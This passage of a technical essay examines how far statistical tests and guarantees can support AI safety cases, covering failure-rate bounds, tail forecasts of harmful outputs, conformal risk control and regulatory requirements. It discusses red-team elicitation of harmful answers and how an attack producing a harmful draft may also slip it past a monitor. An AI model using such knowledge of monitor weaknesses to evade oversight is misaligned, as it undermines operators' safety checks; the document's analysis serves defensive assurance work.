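| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,400 | 500 hours |
| 1 in a million | 3.0 million | 4.7 million | 50,000 hours |
| 1 in a billion | 3.0 billion | 4.7 billion | 50 million hours |

Testing works well for the higher failure rates at the top of the table. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) points out that AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful prompts, is large enough to rule out a 1% failure rate. But a clean result on all 520 prompts cannot rule out rates below about 0.57%, and a developer would need nearly 5,800 sets of that size to rule out a rate of one in a million.

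The trials must also be independent. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics, warns that robot trials may be correlated because they share set-ups or operators. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero or near-zero results that AI developers published. OpenAI's result came from repeated runs of a single task, while Anthropic's counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each. Neither number can go directly into the formula as $n$. A reported 0% without the number of trials is even less useful, since it may be rounded.

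Two papers from 1993 made the classic case against relying on tests to show that a failure rate is very low. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a requirement that the chance of failure in a ten-hour mission be at most one in a billion. If a system just meets it, the expected wait for a single failure is 1.14 million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies. They also examined reliability growth models, which extrapolate from how the failure rate falls as engineers remove bugs. For one experimental program, the trend implied that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs, and that the last would take about 340,000 years to cause a failure.

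Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian methods. If a system has run for some time without failure, an assessor with no prior knowledge can give it only a 50% chance of running that long again without failure, which matches the earlier result for the uniform prior. If the assessor wants a median time to failure of a million hours and can test for only a thousand hours, practically all the confidence has to come from prior beliefs.

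Language models are easier to test than flight controls in one respect, because a developer can run thousands of copies at once on separate requests. Butler and Finelli allow for cases where testing is much faster than use. A system that receives one input a month could meet their requirement after about 16 days of testing, if each test took a tenth of a second. But somebody has to decide whether each output was correct. Littlewood and Strigini write in their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, that cheap simulation has made long tests feasible, so it matters more whether the test set-up and the procedure for judging results can be trusted. If an automated judge overlooks 90% of harmful outputs, three million apparently clean trials rule out only rates above one in 100,000. Littlewood and Strigini also reject the fixed numerical limits that others had read into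 their earlier paper, because what a developer can show depends on the system and the evidence.

The same arithmetic became widely known through self-driving cars. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND study, Kalra and Paddock estimated that demonstrating reliability would take hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions, which existing fleets would need tens or hundreds of years to drive. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) repeated the calculation with conservative Bayesian inference in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. Having 90% prior confidence that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers reduces the requirement from 275 million fatality-free miles to 69 million, while having only 10% confidence raises it to 476 million.

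With this method, a single fatality greatly increases the mileage required. To claim at most 4.12 fatalities per billion miles, the assessor with 90% prior confidence needs about 186 million miles without a fatality, but 3.9 billion if one occurs. A new version also needs more testing. After 69 million fatality-free miles with the old version, an assessor who is 99% confident that the new one is at least as safe needs another 19 million miles, and one who is 80% confident needs another 170 million.

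Developers usually fix the failures they find, so they may care most about kinds of failure they have never seen. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) bounds the probability that the next input causes a failure of an unseen kind. The bound tightens with testing, and the developer can stop testing once it is below a chosen threshold. The method assumes that inputs are independent draws from one source. It can help a developer who has found and catalogued many failures. If testing has found none, every possible failure is of an unseen kind, and the bound cannot be tighter than the one from the rule of three.

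### Extrapolating from the worst cases

A count of failures treats a near miss like a perfectly safe response. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more out of each test query by measuring its elicitation probability $p$, the chance that a sampled response shows the unwanted behaviour. They convert this into a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores:

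$$\log S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b ,$$

where $S(\psi)$ is the share of queries with a score above $\psi$. Extending the line gives a forecast for the worst query in a much larger deployment.

For example, one query in 100 might have an elicitation probability of at least 0.06%, and one in 1,000 at least 0.7%. Between those two points, $-\log p$ falls by a third. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in rarity, the worst query in 100,000 will have an elicitation probability of about 11%, and the worst in a million about 23%.

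Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, with up to 1,000 test queries and up to 90,000 simulated deployment queries. The forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method fits a normal distribution to all the scores, and its forecasts were too low 72% of the time. The forecasts from the first method are useful, but a safety case could not present them as upper bounds, because they come with no confidence level and are too low in a third of cases.

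The method also assumes that the line stays straight far beyond the data, and that the test queries come from the same source as the deployment queries. The second assumption excludes attackers who adapt. The forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of queries.

A later test, in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026), was less favourable. It used prompts from real conversations labelled "toxic" and forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven language models. In the illustrated example, it was too low by a factor of about 60, even though the deployment set was only about eight times the size of the test set.

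They trace such errors to chance, to curvature in the tail, and to rare kinds of input missing from the test set. In one of their experiments, optimised attacks made up 0.32% of prompts. At that rate, a test set of 44 prompts contains no such attack 87% of the time, and extrapolating from the other prompts' scores cannot predict one. A deployment set of 891 prompts contains at least one such attack 94% of the time.

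Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that the forecast becomes accurate. In their main experiments, this reduced the forecast's squared error by factors of 14 to 60. The training needs a safeguard against making the model worse. In a run without one, the forecast improved, but the highest probability of leaking a secret password rose from about 11% to over 50%.

Importance sampling makes rare outputs more common and then corrects for the change. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sample from a deliberately less safe copy of the model. If the copy gives a harmful answer that the original would give a thousand times less often, the answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. They needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct counting would have. The estimate is valid only if the copy can produce every harmful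 output that the original can and the judge recognises harm reliably. Each estimate also applies to only one query, and even an innocent rewording of that query could change the result by several orders of magnitude.

Testing a single response to each query can miss most of the harmful queries a model will sometimes answer. In one study, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of 313 harmful queries when it gave its most likely response, but it answered 74% of them at least once in 10,000 samples.

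*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of a rare event by dividing it into more likely steps. The researchers take the most severe tenth, say, of responses to random prompts, explore prompts similar to the ones that produced them, take the most severe tenth of the new responses, and repeat. Six such steps reach an event with a probability of one in a million. They estimated the probability of extremely long responses with as few as 200 evaluations. The added assumption concerns the prompts, which come from an artificial distribution built from another model's vocabulary. The researchers therefore warn against reading the results as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

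### Detection and repair

Fast correction can turn a high-stakes setting into a low-stakes one. In Christiano's terms, the damage before the system learns from an error is at most $\rho k$, and the operator can lower this bound by reducing either factor. Knight Capital's faulty software lost about 10 million dollars a minute over 45 minutes. If the losses grew evenly, an automatic stop after one minute would have prevented 98% of them.

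Retraining is often too slow for this. A service with a million rounds a day that takes a week to retrain has a $k$ of seven million. If the operator can instead detect a problem and close the filter within a minute, $k$ falls to about 700. Jones and colleagues suggest using their forecasts to monitor a live system, which could warn the operator before the first failure. Because new data would keep arriving, the forecasts would also be less vulnerable to changes in the queries.

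Littlewood and Strigini note that a bad fix to a fault can add an unlimited amount of unreliability, and that only a long period without failures can show that a fix was good. So returning to an earlier version with a long record is usually safer than writing a hurried patch, unless the earlier version has the same fault.

Some harm is impossible to reverse, such as the release of dangerous instructions that somebody has copied. Detection then has to come before the release. A monitor that checks every draft divides the risk into two factors:

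$$P(\text{harmful release}) = P(\text{harmful draft}) \times P(\text{monitor misses it} \mid \text{harmful draft}) .$$

This can reduce the number of tests needed from three million to about 7,400. If each factor is below one in a thousand, the product is below one in a million. About 3,700 requests without a harmful draft, and about 3,700 planted harmful drafts that the monitor catches, are enough to establish both bounds with 95% joint confidence.

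The requests must represent real use, and the planted drafts must be as hard to catch as the real ones. The second condition is especially doubtful. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which separately developed versions of a program failed together more often than independence would imply, partly because some inputs are difficult for every version. Similarly, an attack that makes the assistant produce a harmful draft may also help that draft get past the monitor. If the monitor misses 10% of such drafts rather than 0.1%, the risk per request is one in 10,000, a hundred times the estimate from the tests.

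## Which claims in a safety case such a guarantee can support

A theorem supports one specific claim, but researchers and developers often write a slightly different one in the safety case. Some of these differences change the risk by a factor of ten, even though they look like matters of style.

### How recent proposals word their guarantees

*CORA* (2026) describes a safeguard for AI agents that operate a phone. A model scores the risk of each action the agent proposes, and the agent may act on its own only if the score is at or below a threshold set by conformal risk control. With a 1% target, the paper states that on average "no more than 1% of autonomous actions are harmful". But the theorem averages over all proposed actions, including those the safeguard stops. If the safeguard allows only one action in ten, 10% of the allowed actions could be harmful and the theorem would still hold.

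The same gap appears when the decision concerns a whole system. Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *DEPLOY-RL*, certify controllers for industrial plants that developers trained by trial and error in a simulator. The operator first writes a deployment contract with four parts: the mix of operating conditions, the highest acceptable failure rate (5%), the tolerated probability of a wrong approval (10%) and a fallback controller. The method estimates a new controller's failure rate, adds a margin from calibration, and approves the controller if the total is at most 5%. It rejects the controller if the estimate alone exceeds 5%, and otherwise abstains and leaves the plant to the fallback. The theorem is

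$$P(\text{the method approves the controller and the controller is unsafe}) \le 0.10 ,$$

where an unsafe controller is one that fails in more than 5% of the contract's conditions.

An operator wants to know how likely an approved controller is to be unsafe. The theorem guarantees only that at most 10% of all controllers are both approved and unsafe. If the method approves half of all controllers, up to 20% of the approved ones could be unsafe, and if it approves one in ten, all of them could be. If at most 10% of a developer's controllers are unsafe to begin with, approving every one of them also satisfies the bound. In simulations of a paper mill and a chemical plant, 4.4% of approved controllers failed, which is the figure the operator needs, but it is an experimental result that the theorem doesn't guarantee. The failure rate rose to 19.4% when conditions departed from the contract by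 30%, and regular recalibration brought it down to 9.2%.

The contract also leaves the operator to argue that the new controller is exchangeable with the 500 in the calibration set. A developer who trains many controllers and submits the most promising one breaks exchangeability.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) extends the guarantee from single steps to whole tasks. If a task has at most $H$ steps, and the safeguard misses a violation with probability at most $\delta/H$ at each step, the probability of an unsafe task is at most $\delta$. For tasks of 50 steps and a 1% target, the limit per step is 0.02%, which requires at least 4,999 calibration examples of violations. Calibrating on whole tasks removes the factor of $H$ and lowers the minimum to 99 tasks. A safety case usually needs a claim about whole tasks, so calibrating on them is better when a developer can collect complete tasks that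 resemble future ones.

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose a two-stage certification scheme for regulators, modelled on aviation. In the first stage, a public authority fixes an acceptable failure probability and the range of disturbances the system must withstand. In the second, the developer samples inputs, disturbs each one at random and computes a "definitive, auditable upper bound on the system's true failure rate". The system passes if the bound is no higher than the authority's limit. This separates the value judgement from the measurement, and an outsider can repeat the test without seeing inside the model.

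However, the bound is not distribution-free. It assumes that the network's highest confidence in a wrong answer follows a normal distribution when inputs are disturbed, if necessary after a standard transformation. Levy and Perl report that this assumption often fails for language models when the disturbances are typing errors, and when it fails they would not issue a formal certificate. They also exclude attackers and inputs outside the agreed range.

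Their worked example is an emergency braking system with a limit of one failure in a billion hours. The test uses only images that the network already classifies correctly, so a pedestrian whom it misses without any disturbance does not count. The last step uses Hoeffding's inequality, and for a margin of one in a billion at 99% confidence this requires

$$n = \frac{\ln 100}{2 \cdot (10^{-9})^2} \approx 2.3 \times 10^{18}$$

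images, even if no disturbance ever causes an error. The result would still be a probability per disturbed image, and the safety case would need a further argument to turn it into a probability per hour. Levy and Perl present the example as a proof of concept and leave the certification of a real system to future work.

Eslamimehr (2026), in *SAGE*, designs guardrails for generative AI that cover release, operation and incident response. SAGE uses conformal risk control to set a detector's threshold, with the proviso that "no guarantee is claimed after unmeasured shift". This is an accurate statement of the theorem's scope. Unfortunately, nobody can tell when an unmeasured shift has begun, so the guarantee can lapse without anyone noticing. For other shifts, the operator declares a tolerance $\varepsilon$ in advance, and SAGE computes

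$$\text{robust risk} = (1-\varepsilon) \cdot \text{estimated risk} + \varepsilon \cdot \text{worst possible loss} .$$

With an estimated risk of 0.01%, a worst loss of 1 and a tolerance of 1%, the robust risk is about 1.01%. Nearly all of it comes from the tolerance, which the operator has to justify with a different kind of evidence.

In a short example of statistical reasoning in the safety case template by Lee and colleagues, an organisation accepts a system for deployment because its estimated risk score of 0.18 is below the approved threshold of 0.25. The example doesn't explain what the score measures, how uncertain it is or why 0.25 is tolerable. If the score is the share of test cases that failed, then 9 failures in 50 cases give a 95% upper limit on the failure rate of about 29%, and the system should not pass. With 90 failures in 500 cases, the limit is about 21%, which is below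 the threshold, but the organisation still has to argue that future cases will resemble the tests. Elsewhere in the template, Lee and colleagues ask for uncertainty, worst cases and a justification of the threshold, so the example doesn't meet their own standard.

### What regulators and developers require

In early 2026, Levy and Perl found that no major regulatory framework defined acceptable risk numerically or prescribed a way to verify it. The EU's AI Act requires technical documentation on risk management and accuracy for high-risk systems, but the relevant articles do not specify the form of the evidence. An amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

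Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can sign the EU AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025), which commits them to estimating each systemic risk, setting their own criteria for accepting it, and deciding on that basis whether to proceed. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* explains that the estimate must cover both the probability and the severity of harm, but may be quantitative, semi-quantitative or qualitative. A signatory can therefore still describe a risk as "low" without giving a number.

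American law mainly requires disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027 (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Neither law sets a maximum probability of harm. The risk management framework from NIST, the US standards agency, is voluntary and lets organisations define their own risk tolerance.

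The UK AI Security Institute's template for cyber risk includes a numerical time limit. According to Barrett and colleagues, one of its claims is that the developer takes the system offline within seven days of a new type of AI-enabled attack. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy also gives a numerical threshold for AI-accelerated research, a doubling of the rate of progress, but the "strong argument" it recommends has no numerical risk limit. On chemical and biological weapons, the company expects to meet its recommendation but says it "cannot make guarantees about an evolving landscape with continually adaptive attackers".

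In *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, Denney and Pai (2024) give an example of a numerical requirement from aviation. An aircraft that taxis by itself may run off the side of the runway at most once per million taxi operations. They turn this target into an indicator that an operator can check, a count of no more than one such event in a million operations. But the count varies by chance, so an aircraft type exactly at the target would exceed the limit 26% of the time, and one with three times the target rate would pass 20% of the time.

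A developer can thus satisfy most current rules without a statistical guarantee. If it still wants to make a numerical claim, it has to choose the number and defend every premise itself.

### A claim about the next six months

Suppose the operator of the filtered assistant claims: "The assistant will release at most 300 harmful outputs in the next six months." The operator caps traffic at 10,000 requests a day, or 1.82 million in 182 days. The filter follows the update rule with a target of 0.01% and a step size of 0.05, starting from a strictness of 0.6 and never relaxing below it. Reviewers label every released output, and the service pauses if a label takes longer than 100 rounds. Then

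$$\text{errors} \le 0.0001 \times 1{,}820{,}000 + 8 + 100 = 290 .$$

Eight errors raise the strictness from 0.6 to its maximum useful value of 1, and up to 100 more can occur because labelling is delayed. The inequality always holds when its conditions are met, so any doubt about the claim is doubt about its premises.

| Premise | Evidence | Strongest defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The measured errors are the harm that matters | Second reviews and planted harmful drafts | A user combines several outputs that look harmless one by one |
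| Reviewers find errors in time | Labelling times and the automatic pause | Some outputs, such as code with a hidden flaw, look harmless for months |
| The fallback is harmless | Tests of refusals and of handovers to staff | The filter closes for everyone at once and staff cannot cope |
| No single error exceeds a stated amount of damage | Spending limits, restricted tools and tests of what the model cannot do | One set of usable weapon instructions outweighs all other errors |
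| The filter and its update rule stay in place | A log of all changes and checks that all traffic passes through the filter | The operator resets the filter to restore service |

The first premise is especially weak if the reviewers are AI models. Eslamimehr tested three language models as judges on 39 examples. Their median score had a rank correlation of 0.578 with the reference labels, which passed the study's minimum of 0.5. If the assistant's reviewers recognise only two-thirds of harmful outputs, a limit of 290 measured errors allows about 435 real ones.

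The timing of labels matters even more. If labels took seven days, which is the time the cyber template allows for its whole response, the limit would rise from 290 to about 70,000. Barrett and colleagues also point out that it's hard to assess whether monitoring will catch attacks of a kind nobody has seen. The automatic pause guarantees that reviewers label outputs promptly, but they may still misunderstand what they are reviewing.

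The premise about the fallback conflicts with the one about keeping the filter in place. In the worst case, 108 errors occur before the filter can respond, and their labels raise its strictness to 6. The strictness then falls by only 0.000005 per round, so the assistant refuses every request for about a million rounds, or 100 days. Few operators would tolerate that. But resetting the strictness to 0.6 allows another 108 errors, which raises the limit to 398, so a single reset invalidates the claim.

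The change may also be gradual. Denney and Pai describe practical drift, in which operators loosen safeguards step by step to improve performance. As long as no accident follows, the system appears safe, although its risk has risen above the approved level. The assistant's operators could, for example, exempt trusted customers from the filter or let reviewers skip categories that rarely cause trouble.

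Company policies can also change. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. The current policy separates the company's plans from its recommendations for the industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following unilaterally. Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that if one developer paused, the least careful ones could end up setting the pace. Whether or not that argument is right, a company's current policy is only moderate evidence of what it will do under pressure in six months.

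SAGE offers a technical remedy for some of this. A signed document ties a release's approval to a particular model, prompt, set of tools and expiry date, and any material change takes the system out of service until independent approvers sign again. Eslamimehr specifies the signing service but has not deployed it. If the assistant's operator adopted a similar scheme that covered the filter's settings, nobody could reset the filter unnoticed.

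### From confidence in the premises to confidence in the claim

Barrett and colleagues calculated how doubts accumulate in a small part of the cyber inability case. The part has seven components, and the conclusion needs all of them. If the components are independent and equally well supported, 95% confidence in the conclusion requires confidence $p$ in each, where

$$p^7 = 0.95, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx 0.993 .$$

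A more cautious method subtracts the doubts about all components from 100% and also requires about 99.3% confidence. Barrett and colleagues expect such confidence to be extremely difficult to reach, and the complete case has many more components.

The assistant's claim has five premises, so 95% confidence in it requires about 99% confidence in each. If the operator is 90% confident in each premise, subtracting the five 10% doubts leaves 50% confidence that all of them hold. That rises to 59% if the premises are independent, and to 90% if any event that breaks one would break all five. The operator therefore has to consider how the premises might fail together, as well as how likely each is to fail.

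These figures also limit how low a future risk the operator can claim. With 99% confidence in each premise, the operator can say only that the probability of more than 300 harmful outputs is at most 5%. To lower that bound to one in a million, the operator's doubt about each premise would have to average one in five million. No operator could justify such confidence in its reviewers or its own future decisions, however strong the theorem.

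Barrett and colleagues warn that many of the inputs are subjective, and that splitting a vague premise into several explicit ones may lower the calculated confidence even though it improves the case. The calculation is more useful for finding the premise that most needs work than for certifying that overall confidence is high enough.

### The sentence that each guarantee supports

Other guarantees need other premises. The table applies six kinds to the filtered assistant.

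| Guarantee | Sentence it supports | Sentence it does not support | Premise that would bridge them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal, at 1% | "Averaged over possible calibration sets, our procedure gives at most a 1% chance of an error on the next case." | "This filter has at most a 1% chance of an error on the next case." | Our calibration set was not an unlucky one. |
| Training-conditional, at 1% | "With 95% confidence, this filter's error probability is at most 1% on a new case from the tested source." | "This filter's error probability will be at most 1% next month." | Next month's cases come from the tested source. |
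| Pathwise, with the settings above | "Reviewers will find at most 290 errors in the next 1.82 million rounds." | "The next request is unlikely to end in an error." | The risk in the next round is not far above the long-run limit. |
| Betting bound after 10,000 clean rounds | "With 95% confidence, the average risk in those rounds was below 0.03%." | "The risk in the next round is below 0.03%." | The next round is no riskier than the past average. |
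| Calibrated forecasts | "About 1% of the rounds to which we gave a 1% risk ended in an error." | "Our 1% forecast for the next round reflects knowledge of the risk." | We fixed the forecasting rule in advance, it told risky rounds from safe ones, and conditions have not changed. |
| Conservative Bayesian inference | "Anyone who accepts our prior beliefs should be at least 95% confident that the next 10,000 rounds will be free of errors." | "The next 10,000 rounds have at most a 5% chance of an error." | The prior beliefs are well founded, and neither the system nor its use changes. |

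A safety case should state that a pathwise guarantee holds only over the long run. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) uses conformal decision theory to control an AI system and correctly describes the result as long-run risk control without distributional assumptions. If a safety case leaves out "long-run", a reader may wrongly think the guarantee covers the next action.

### How much of the case can a guarantee carry?

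The argument for resting a safety case on a guarantee is that the alternatives are often vague. To obtain a guarantee, the developer must name a tolerable risk in advance, as Prinster and colleagues recommend. Levy and Perl add that a second test can refute a numerical certificate, whereas records of oversight procedures contain no claim about behaviour that a test could refute. This argument is convincing for frequent, recoverable errors that reviewers can label quickly. For example, a developer could reasonably build the safety case for a summarising tool around a limit on unflagged errors.

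One argument for using guarantees only as supporting evidence is that the evidence for the five premises comes from inspections, severity limits and checks on the organisation, and none of it from the theorem. Feakins and colleagues argue that safety cases need to consider a system's capabilities throughout its life, while a guarantee typically covers one component under fixed conditions. Still, the guarantee is useful in the assistant's case because, with the update rule, the operator doesn't have to predict how many attacks will come or how many will succeed.

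A third group of arguments relies on how the system works. For example, an assistant without network access cannot send data out. In SAGE, Eslamimehr makes such an argument mathematically, modeling incident handling with nine states and 13 possible transitions. In the model, no ordinary component can move the system into a state in which it may disclose user data to outsiders, so the probability of disclosure by such a component is zero, whatever the inputs and however often each transition occurs. The argument needs neither exchangeability nor data, but the safety case has to show that the real software matches the model.

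Such proofs are much harder for the neural network itself. Levy and Perl note that exact verification becomes intractable beyond a few thousand neurons, and a language model has far more. For now, these arguments mostly concern the permissions and connections around the model.

Arguments from a model of the world go further by tracing how an error would lead to harm. For the taxiing aircraft, Denney and Pai draw a chain from causes, such as a faulty controller or invisible runway markings, through leaving the centre line to running off the runway. Five safeguards can interrupt the chain, each with an estimated probability of working. An analyst can use the model to calculate the effect of relaxing one safeguard without waiting for an accident. An equivalent model for the assistant would estimate how many people seek dangerous instructions, what they could do with them and who might stop them,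 none of which can be learned from a count of harmful outputs.

The weakness of a world model is what it leaves out, including causes that nobody thought of and safeguards that fail together. Eslamimehr gives a simple bound for the second problem. If a common cause disables all detectors with probability at most $\gamma$, and two detectors otherwise miss harm independently with probabilities of at most $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$, then

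$$P(\text{both miss}) \le \gamma + (1-\gamma)\,\varepsilon_1 \varepsilon_2 .$$

Two detectors that each miss 1% of cases would together miss 0.01% if their failures were independent. With a 0.5% chance that both fail for a shared reason, the bound on their joint miss rate rises to 0.51%, and adding detectors with the same weakness cannot bring it below 0.5%.

A developer can combine these approaches by using a statistical guarantee for an individual safeguard inside a world model. For example, a training-conditional guarantee could supply the filter's miss rate for a defined group of requests. If a single harmful output could cause a catastrophe, that rate is unlikely to be low enough on its own, and the safety case has to rely mainly on showing that the assistant cannot produce the output or that nobody could use it to cause the catastrophe.
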